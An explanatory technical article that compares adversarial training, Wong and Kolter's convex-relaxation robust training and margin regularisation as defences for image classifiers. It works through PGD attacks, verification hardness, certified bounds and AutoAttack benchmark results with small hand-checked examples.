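# Adversarial training, convex-relaxation training and margin regularisation as defences for image classifiers: a comparison

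## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that uses the pixel values of a picture to assign it a label, such as "stop sign" or "7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. An attacker who knows the network can usually alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still change the label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained an ordinary network that misread 1.07 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits. When an attack could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, the error rose to 81.68 per cent.

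Several methods try to remove the weakness during training. Adversarial training (AT), in the form given in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), trains the network on the altered pictures that an attack finds. Wong and Kolter's robust-loss training (KW) trains the network to minimise a provable overestimate of the damage any attack could do. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) introduces maximum-margin regularisation (MMR), which adds a geometric penalty to ordinary training, and also combines the penalty with adversarial training (MMR+AT). These methods are hard to rank against each other and against standard training because nobody can simply count a network's errors under attack.

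### The network and its ordinary training

All the networks here are ReLU networks, which pass an input x, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

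Each hidden unit is therefore either on or off at a given input. The inputs that share an on–off pattern form a linear region, where the network is a single affine function because only weighted sums and constants remain. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into a finite but usually enormous number of these regions, each with flat sides.

Standard training adjusts the weights, written θ, to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the training images. For an image x with correct class y, the loss is

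L(θ, x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(f_s(x) − f_y(x))), with the sum over all wrong classes s.

The loss is close to zero when the correct class scores much higher than every other class, and it rises when another class scores higher. Because the loss depends only on the scores at x itself, a network can have almost zero loss on every training image and still change its decision when an image is altered very slightly.

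### What the attacker may change

To ask whether a network withstands small changes, one has to fix what "small" means. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values, and let those values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual measures are norms:

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes;
- the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance;
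- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

The radius ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. An image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.1, which looks like faint grain over the whole picture. An ℓ1 radius of 1 allows one pixel to be turned from black to white, or ten pixels to be moved by 0.1 each. An ℓ2 radius of 0.3 allows one pixel to be moved by 0.3, nine by 0.1 each, or all 784 by about 0.01 each. The set of perturbations within a radius is called a norm ball, even when it isn't round (the ℓ∞ ball is a cube). In a harsher threat model, the union of norm balls, the attacker may use any perturbation that fits within at least one of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii.

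### One objective, approached from two sides

Mądry and colleagues wrote down what a defender would like to achieve as a pair of nested problems:

minimise over θ the average, over images (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer's outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the trainer succeeds, no perturbation within the radius raises the loss much, whichever attack produces it.

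The trouble is the inner maximum. For a deep network the loss is a rugged function of δ, and no practical method is sure to find its highest point. AT settles for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss in repeated gradient steps while staying within the radius. Whatever PGD finds is a real perturbation, so its loss cannot exceed the true maximum. KW comes from the other side, with a quantity that Wong and Kolter prove to be at least as large as the true maximum. For every image, then,

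loss at the PGD point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ KW's robust loss.

The order of these quantities explains much of what follows. Lowering the left-hand one does not ensure that the middle one is small, because a better attack may find a perturbation that PGD missed. Lowering the right-hand one does limit how large the middle one can be, but training may use much of the network's capacity to guard against perturbations that do not exist.

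MMR adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss and does not estimate the worst-case loss. The penalty, weighted by λ, grows when a training image is too close to the decision boundary or to the border of its linear region. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top score is tied, so a tiny change to the input can flip the label.

### Robust error and the two bounds around it

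Clean error is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share that it gets wrong either unmodified or after some perturbation within a given radius. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, define robust error as the largest classification error possible when every test image can be perturbed within a fixed set. Robust error depends on the norm and radius, so a reported figure can't be interpreted without them.

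Robust error usually cannot be computed exactly, so papers report a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound, called the attack bound, is the share of test images on which an attack succeeds. The upper bound, called the certified bound, is the share of test images that a verifier could not prove safe. A verifier is an algorithm that looks for certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the radius changes the decision on a given image.

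In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a network misclassifies 30, so its clean error is 3 per cent. Those 30 also count towards robust error, since the attacker is free to change nothing. An attack breaks 70 of the other 970, which gives an attack bound of (30 + 70)/1,000, or 10 per cent. A verifier proves 820 images safe, leaving 180 without a certificate, so the certified bound is 18 per cent. The true robust error lies between 10 and 18 per cent, because there are 80 images that the attack could not break and the verifier could not prove safe. If a better attack broke 12 of those 80 and a better verifier proved 50 others safe, the range for the same network would narrow to between 11.2 and 13 per cent.

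The original papers differ in two ways that can confuse readers. Wong and Kolter use "robust error" for the certified bound itself. Croce and colleagues sometimes report the average distance to the decision boundary instead of an error rate. This reverses the bounds, so an attack gives the upper bound and a verifier gives the lower one.

### Why the exact figure is out of reach

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a set true, where each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

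The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the terms of a clause (with 1 − x standing for a negated variable), then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. The sum of these values over all n clauses equals n exactly when the assignment makes every clause true. But inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which Katz and colleagues rule out with extra units and extra conditions on the output. A shorter way is to subtract min(x, 1 − x), which a ReLU can compute, from the total for each input x. The total then reaches n only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

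The inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5). Whether a perturbation within that radius can raise this score to n is therefore an ordinary robustness question, and answering it solves the puzzle.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer, even when the number of inputs is kept small. If a standard conjecture about 3-SAT holds, the best general method is essentially to list the network's linear regions one by one, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

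These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify, depending mostly on how many of their ReLUs are unstable. As the perturbation ranges over the ball, the input to each ReLU ranges over an interval. If the interval lies wholly above zero, the unit is on and passes its input through, and if it lies wholly below zero, the unit is off and outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable, and a verifier can treat it as affine. A unit is unstable if its interval contains both positive and negative values. A complete verifier, which decides every case given enough time, may have to try both states of each unstable unit, and 30 such units already allow about a billion combinations. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual alternative, an incomplete verifier, which replaces the exponential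 search with a relaxation that runs in polynomial time but may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. Wong and Kolter's relaxation treats stable units exactly, so all of its looseness comes from the unstable ones.

### The distance to a flat boundary

For one kind of classifier the distance to the decision boundary has a closed formula, and MMR builds on it. Suppose the boundary is a hyperplane, the set of points z with w·z + b = 0, and let x lie off it. A perturbation δ reaches the hyperplane when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, that is, when w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

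|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ℓq is the dual of ℓp. Putting the two together gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, and some δ always attains equality, so the distance is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The best attack under ℓ∞ therefore moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, while the best attack under ℓ1 applies the whole budget to the pixel with the largest weight.

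The choice of norm can decide the verdict. Imagine a linear classifier on 784 pixels in which every weight is 0.01 and w·x + b = 0.5. The dual norms of w are 7.84 for ℓ∞, 0.28 for ℓ2 and 0.01 for ℓ1, so the distances come to about 0.064, 1.8 and 50. At radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 respectively, the image falls to the ℓ∞ attacker and is safe by a wide margin from the others. (The formula ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which can only lengthen the distances.)

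### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show where the methods part ways. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = h₁ + h₂ − 1,

where m is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class. At the point (1, 0.5) the hidden units take the values 1.5 and 0.5, so m = 1 and the decision is correct.

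The true ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.5. Since ReLU(t) ≥ t, the margin m is at least (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1. It therefore stays positive as long as x₁ is above 0.5, so the attacker has to lower x₁ by at least 0.5. Lowering it by exactly 0.5 leads to (0.5, 0.5), where h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and m = 0. At any smaller radius ε the worst margin is 1 − 2ε, which is 0.4 at radius 0.3. A correct verifier can report a worst margin of at most 0.4 at that radius.

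The hyperplane formula gives the same distance. With both units on, m = 2x₁ − 1, so the weights are (2, 0) and their ℓ1 norm is 2. Dividing the margin of 1 by this norm gives 0.5. The formula alone does not prove this distance, because it assumes that those weights hold everywhere in the ball. They do at radius 0.2, where x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and both units are stable. At radius 0.3, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so h₂ is unstable and the network follows a different affine function in part of the ball.

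### The shared test bed

The main comparisons come from Croce and colleagues, who tested the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and from Croce and Hein, who added ℓ1 and the union of all three. Both papers use the same four image datasets and the same radii.

| Dataset | Images | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing, grey | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
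| German Traffic Signs (GTS) | photographs of road signs, colour | 3 | 0.2 | 4/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour | 2 | 0.1 | 2/255 |

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but is harder to classify. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values. No norm ball contains another at these settings, so a certificate for one norm does not automatically cover the others.

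The main network is a small convolutional one (CNN) that both papers took from Wong and Kolter. Its two convolutional layers slide grids of 4 × 4 weights across the image two pixels at a time, with 16 grids in the first layer and 32 in the second. A dense layer of 100 units follows, each taking the whole output of the previous layer as input, and a second dense layer then produces the class scores. The MNIST version has 4,804 ReLUs, compared with 300 in each of the aircraft-control networks on which Katz and colleagues tried their verifier. The network is still tiny for image recognition, and on CIFAR-10 it misclassifies about a quarter of the unmodified images even after standard training.

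Croce and colleagues computed their ℓ∞ bounds on the first 1,000 test images and their ℓ2 bounds on the full test sets, while Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for every norm. With 1,000 images, a robust error of 10 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point, so small gaps between two defences may be noise.

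## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training repeats its attack before every weight update, so that the altered images always match the current network. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, with PGD and an ℓ∞ radius ε, one round goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ within the ball of radius ε around the training image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move every pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss: xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)).
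3. Project the result back into the ball: any pixel that now differs from its original value by more than ε returns to the nearest value allowed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Give the final image the original label y, and adjust the weights θ to lower the loss on it.

PGD treats the loss as linear over each short step, and the best ℓ∞ attack on a linear function needs only the gradient signs used in step 2. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of length ε from the original image. PGD starts from a new random point each time an image comes up in training, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per update.

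### A run of PGD by hand

The two-input network from the previous section has the margin m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, and its decision at (1, 0.5) doesn't change under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5. With a radius of 0.6, x₁ can fall to 0.4 and x₂ to −0.1. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), so the attack raises the loss by lowering m. To keep the numbers simple, it starts at (1, 0.5) and takes steps of length 0.6.

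At (1, 0.5) both units are on and m = 2x₁ − 1, so only x₁ matters. One full step takes the point to (0.4, 0.5), where x₁ − x₂ = −0.1, so the second unit is off and m = 0.9 + 0 − 1 = −0.1. The network now misclassifies the point, and an FGSM attack would stop here.

PGD computes a new gradient. With the second unit off, m = x₁ + x₂ − 1, so lowering either input lowers m. A full step leads to (−0.2, −0.1), and the projection returns x₁ to 0.4. At (0.4, −0.1) the units take the values 0.3 and 0.5, which gives m = −0.2. No point in the ball gives a lower m, because m is never below 2x₁ − 1 and x₁ is at least 0.4.

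A different starting point can lead to a different endpoint. From (0.9, 1), where the second unit is off, the first step lowers both inputs and the projection gives (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is also −0.2.

The trainer then updates the weights using the point PGD found. If that point is (0.4, −0.1) and the first layer is held fixed, one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the two output weights from 1 to about 1.017 and 1.028, and the constant from −1 to about −0.945. The margin at the attacked point rises from −0.2 to about −0.126. Many such updates, over many images, move the decision boundary out of the balls.

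### Why the trainer may use that gradient

The attacked image depends on the weights, since PGD would have ended somewhere else on a different network. It isn't obvious, then, that the trainer can hold the image fixed while computing the weight gradient. The justification is a theorem by Danskin. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image, the inner maximum of the training objective. If the loss is continuously differentiable in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

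∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

To first order, a small change in the weights affects the loss only directly, because the attacker cannot raise the loss by adjusting δ* in response.

Real training meets neither condition exactly. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, which Mądry and colleagues disregard because the kinks have measure zero and training should practically never land on one. PGD may also stop at a local maximum. They argue that the update then still makes progress against an attacker confined to a smaller set of perturbations, in which that local maximum is the global one. This is a much weaker guarantee than progress on the original objective. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example where even this guarantee fails. The attacker has to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat for negative x′,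 and an attack that stops there gives the trainer a gradient of zero.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a small step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. It contradicts a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which states that such a step lowers the worst-case loss at any maximiser where the gradient isn't zero. The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but this doesn't imply that a step in the opposite direction lowers it. For example, with a single weight θ, two perturbations with losses 1 + θ and 1 − 2θ tie at θ = 0. A step against the gradient at the first perturbation lowers θ. At θ = −0.1, the first loss has fallen to 0.9, but the second has risen to 1.2.

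Latorre and colleagues also built a training method on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster in the early stages, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a layer's values). They say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the PGD gradient is therefore mostly empirical. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

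### The original experiments

Papers on adversarial training usually report attacked accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It equals 100 per cent minus the attack bound, so a stronger attack can only lower it.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, three times the radius in the shared test bed. Their network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a dense layer of 1,024 units. After standard training, its accuracy was 99.2 per cent on clean images and 6.4 per cent under FGSM. After adversarial training with an attack of 40 steps of size 0.01, its clean accuracy was 98.8 per cent. It scored 93.2 per cent against one run of that 40-step attack and 89.3 per cent against the strongest attack they tried, 20 runs of 100 steps.

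On CIFAR-10 the radius was 8/255, four times that of the test bed, and the training attack took seven steps of 2/255. The two networks compared were a residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, and a version with layers ten times as wide. The last two columns give accuracy under attack.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
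| Simple | standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Simple | on FGSM images | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Simple | on PGD images | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | on FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | on PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on FGSM images show why the inner attack has to be strong. They classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, because a one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them, but they have no protection against PGD.

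Width mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy. PGD training lowered the simple network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide one's by 7.9, while the wide network was only 2.1 points more accurate under attack. PGD training can fail completely when a network has too little capacity. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with 2 and 4 filters and kept doubling them. The small networks trained with PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they learned to classify normally when trained without the attack. This is a reason for caution about the shared comparison, where every method uses the same small CNN, though at much smaller radii.

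A network that is robust at one radius may not be robust at a slightly larger one. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, report that an MNIST network trained at radius 0.3 had 91 per cent accuracy under attack at that radius, but 15 per cent at 0.4. Training from random initial weights failed at radii above about 0.35. When they trained the 0.3 network for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at 0.4, its accuracy under attack at 0.4 rose to 90 per cent. The earlier failure was evidently a problem with the optimisation, since the network had enough capacity.

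### Does resisting PGD mean resisting every gradient attack?

Besides claiming that their networks resist PGD, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks.

Their main evidence came from running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five example images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The two end points in the hand example also had equal losses, but a flat stretch connects them, whereas in the real networks the loss dipped between one maximum and another.

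The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five images, and similar losses do not guarantee that the classifier makes the same decision. On MNIST, increasing the number of starting points for the 40-step attack from one to 20 lowered accuracy under attack from 93.2 to 90.4 per cent, so 2.8 per cent of the test images were misclassified only from a later start. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima of the loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

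Shaeiri and colleagues found that MNIST networks could apparently be trained with PGD at radii of 0.5 and more. At these radii an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. If the loss under PGD still falls, PGD must be missing perturbations as simple as this one.

The broadest test came from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds:

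- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does the same while aiming in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's scores and no gradients.

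The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. If someone multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The basic DLR loss is

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over the wrong classes i,

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the loss doesn't change.

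The conjecture does not hold in general. One network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48 per cent accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00 per cent under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Both attacks are first-order and differ mainly in the loss they maximise. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from published defences and found lower accuracy than reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

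The networks of Mądry and colleagues were far more robust. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered their reported robust accuracy from 47.04 to 44.04 per cent. (The reported figures in this comparison differ slightly from those in the 2017 paper.) Its three gradient-based attacks each gave between 44.28 and 44.75 per cent, as one would expect from the conjecture for a network trained this way.

On MNIST the reported accuracy fell from 89.62 to 88.50 per cent, mainly because of Square Attack. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.56 per cent, compared with 90.57 for the best gradient-based component. The claim of robustness to first-order attacks therefore still holds literally, but it doesn't cover Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. The network's weights may explain why random search worked better. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only three of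 its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer merely thresholds the image. When a pixel is below the threshold, the gradient through that filter is zero, even if a permitted change would push the pixel above it. Random search can still find such a change because it doesn't depend on the gradient.

The most resistant MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested had been trained by Zhang and colleagues for provable robustness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 per cent, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32 per cent. Adversarial training provides no such proof, and one is often hard to produce afterwards with a verifier.

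### The record on CIFAR-10 since then

AutoAttack became the common test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs it on every entry, and according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) it is still the standard tool there. The paper *RobustBench* explains that the leaderboard also accepts attacks designed for a single defence because new defences may adapt to AutoAttack. In late 2020 the network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 29th on the CIFAR-10 list for radius 8/255, and the best entry had a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent.

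By 2024 the best accuracy under AutoAttack had reached 73.71 per cent, with 93.68 per cent clean accuracy, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The RobustBench ranks in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still put that network first on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly more, 74.97 per cent with 95.76 per cent clean accuracy, for a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21 per cent for a large network modified after training, but that network was tested against 50-step PGD, so the result doesn't belong in the same ranking.

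The core of the method has changed little, but the scale has grown. Both teams train on ten-step PGD images with a loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, mostly pictures from generative models. Because of the ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, and the whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

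Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. If an epoch means the usual 50,000 images, that is 500 million samples, which would take about 43 hours at the speed they report. In a shorter test with a smaller transformer, they varied only the data. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85 per cent with only the original images and 73.77 per cent when nine in every ten images were generated. Without such resources, accuracy is much as it was in 2017. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives 46.95 per cent under AutoAttack for a small residual network after plain PGD training.

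More scale alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic data, reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training samples, and the other letters are fitted constants. However large N and D become, the term E remains, and it corresponds to an attacked accuracy of about 90 per cent. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

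Some of the remaining error may come from invalid test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid because no object was recognisable or the picture now looked like another class. Without these images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.49 per cent. People would score about 90 per cent on the full attacked test set, assuming they correctly classify every image that the network does. Three team members are a small and hardly neutral panel, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 per pixel never alters what a picture shows.

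## How does robust-loss training prove robustness?

Adversarial training uses an attack to search for harmful perturbations, and the attack may miss some. Wong and Kolter instead take every output the network could produce for perturbations within the radius, enclose these outputs in a larger set with a simpler shape, and train the network until even the worst point in that set gets the correct label.

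### A simple set around every reachable output

For an image x and a radius ε, the reachable set consists of the score vectors f(x + δ) for all perturbations δ within the radius. The image is safe if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in this set. But the set is usually not convex (it has dents), and finding its worst point is the NP-complete problem from the first section. The search is much easier on a convex set, so Wong and Kolter build one that contains the reachable set. If the correct class has the highest score throughout this larger set, the image is safe. The proof can still fail for a safe image, because the larger set may include score vectors that no permitted perturbation produces, and another class may score highest in one of them.

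Only the unstable ReLUs cause dents, so only they need replacing. Let the input t of such a unit range from ℓ, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The true output z = max(0, t) follows a bent line from (ℓ, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Wong and Kolter allow any pair (t, z) in the triangle with these three corners, which three inequalities describe:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u(t − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The two lower edges of the triangle are the ReLU itself, and the upper edge joins its ends. If t runs from −0.3 to 1.3, a unit with input 0 outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to about 0.24. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that this limits all verifiers that relax the network one layer at a time.

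The rest of the network consists of weighted sums, and an ℓ∞ ball only limits each pixel to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. Finding the smallest margin f_y − f_s between the correct class y and a wrong class s is therefore a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. A handwritten digit needs nine such programs, one for each wrong class. If all nine minima are positive, the image has a certificate.

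Standard software can solve such programs, but too slowly to do so for every image in every round of training. According to *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020), a solver took 34 to 1,523 times as long as Fast-Lin, which computes almost the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018).

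### One backward pass instead of a solver

Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid the solver. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any feasible point gives a lower bound on the original minimum. The bound remains valid even if a poor choice of point makes it weaker. For this linear program, the dual has the form of a network run backwards, much like the pass that computes gradients in ordinary training.

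The backward pass carries a coefficient for each unit, which records how the bound depends on that unit. It starts at the scores, with +1 for the correct class and −1 for the wrong class s. At a layer of weights W, it multiplies the coefficients by the transpose of W. At a ReLU it does one of three things:

- if the unit is off throughout the ball, the coefficient becomes 0;
- if the unit is on throughout the ball, the coefficient stays the same;
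- if the unit is unstable, a negative coefficient is multiplied by u/(u − ℓ) and a positive one by a slope α, which may be any number from 0 to 1.

The two cases for an unstable unit correspond to edges of the triangle. The margin is lowest when units with negative coefficients output as much as possible and units with positive coefficients output as little as possible. The upper edge, with slope u/(u − ℓ), gives an upper bound on the output. Any line z = αt with α between 0 and 1 gives a lower bound, because it stays on or below the ReLU.

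Let a be the coefficients that arrive at the pixels, and let v be the coefficient of an unstable unit after its multiplication. With the signs reversed from Wong and Kolter's notation to make it easier to read, the lower bound on the margin is

J = a·x + B − ε‖a‖₁ + Σ ℓ · max(0, −v), with the sum over all unstable units.

B is the sum of the constants that the layers add, each multiplied by its coefficient. By Hölder's inequality, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower a linear function with weights a by at most ε‖a‖₁. The final sum is zero or negative, and it arises because the upper edge of a triangle passes above the origin.

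If the perturbation is bounded in an ℓp norm instead, the only change to this formula is that the dual norm ‖a‖_q replaces ‖a‖₁, so the same code can certify against ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations.

Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − ℓ) rather than optimising it, so an unstable unit multiplies positive and negative coefficients by the same number. This makes the backward pass linear, so the computer can process many sets of starting coefficients together as a matrix. Weng and colleagues derived the same procedure without duality, by replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds layer by layer.

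The procedure still needs ℓ and u for every unit. In the first layer, the input to a unit with weights w and constant b ranges from w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ to w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁. The algorithm then works through the later layers in order, treating each unit's input as if it were the network's output and computing J for it and for its negative. A loose interval in an early layer enlarges the triangles and so loosens later intervals, though far less than plain interval arithmetic does. For one output of a random network, whose true range was 1.81 to 1.85, interval arithmetic alone gave −11.68 to 13.47.

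### A certificate by hand

The two-input network from the first section has the margin m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1. At the point (1, 0.5), the true worst margin within an ℓ∞ radius ε is 1 − 2ε for ε ≤ 0.5. When ε = 0.4, this worst margin is 0.2, and the method proves the point safe in three steps.

1. Bound the units. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays between 0.7 and 2.3, so the first unit is on. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, so the second unit is unstable, with slope 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125.
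2. Go backwards. Both units start with coefficient 1. The first keeps it and the second drops to 0.8125. At the inputs, the coefficients are a = (1 + 0.8125, 1 − 0.8125) = (1.8125, 0.1875).
3. Add up. The product a·x is 1.90625, the constant is −1, and ε‖a‖₁ is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. No unstable unit has a negative coefficient, so the last sum is zero and J = 1.90625 − 1 − 0.8, or about 0.106.

The bound is positive, so no perturbation within the radius changes the decision. At ε = 0.45, the second unit's input ranges from −0.4 to 1.4, the slope falls to about 0.778, and J is about −0.011. The proof therefore fails, although the point is safe by a margin of 0.1. The method certifies the point up to a radius of about 0.445, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5.

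All the slack in this example comes from the fixed slope. With α = 1 the same calculation gives exactly 0.2 at ε = 0.4, and so would a solver for the linear program. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, instead takes slope 1 if u is at least as large as |ℓ| and slope 0 otherwise, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Here it would choose 1 and certify every radius below 0.5. α-CROWN, a refinement that *Beta-CROWN* (2021) also describes, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. The verifier that won the VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2025 is based on α-CROWN, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026).

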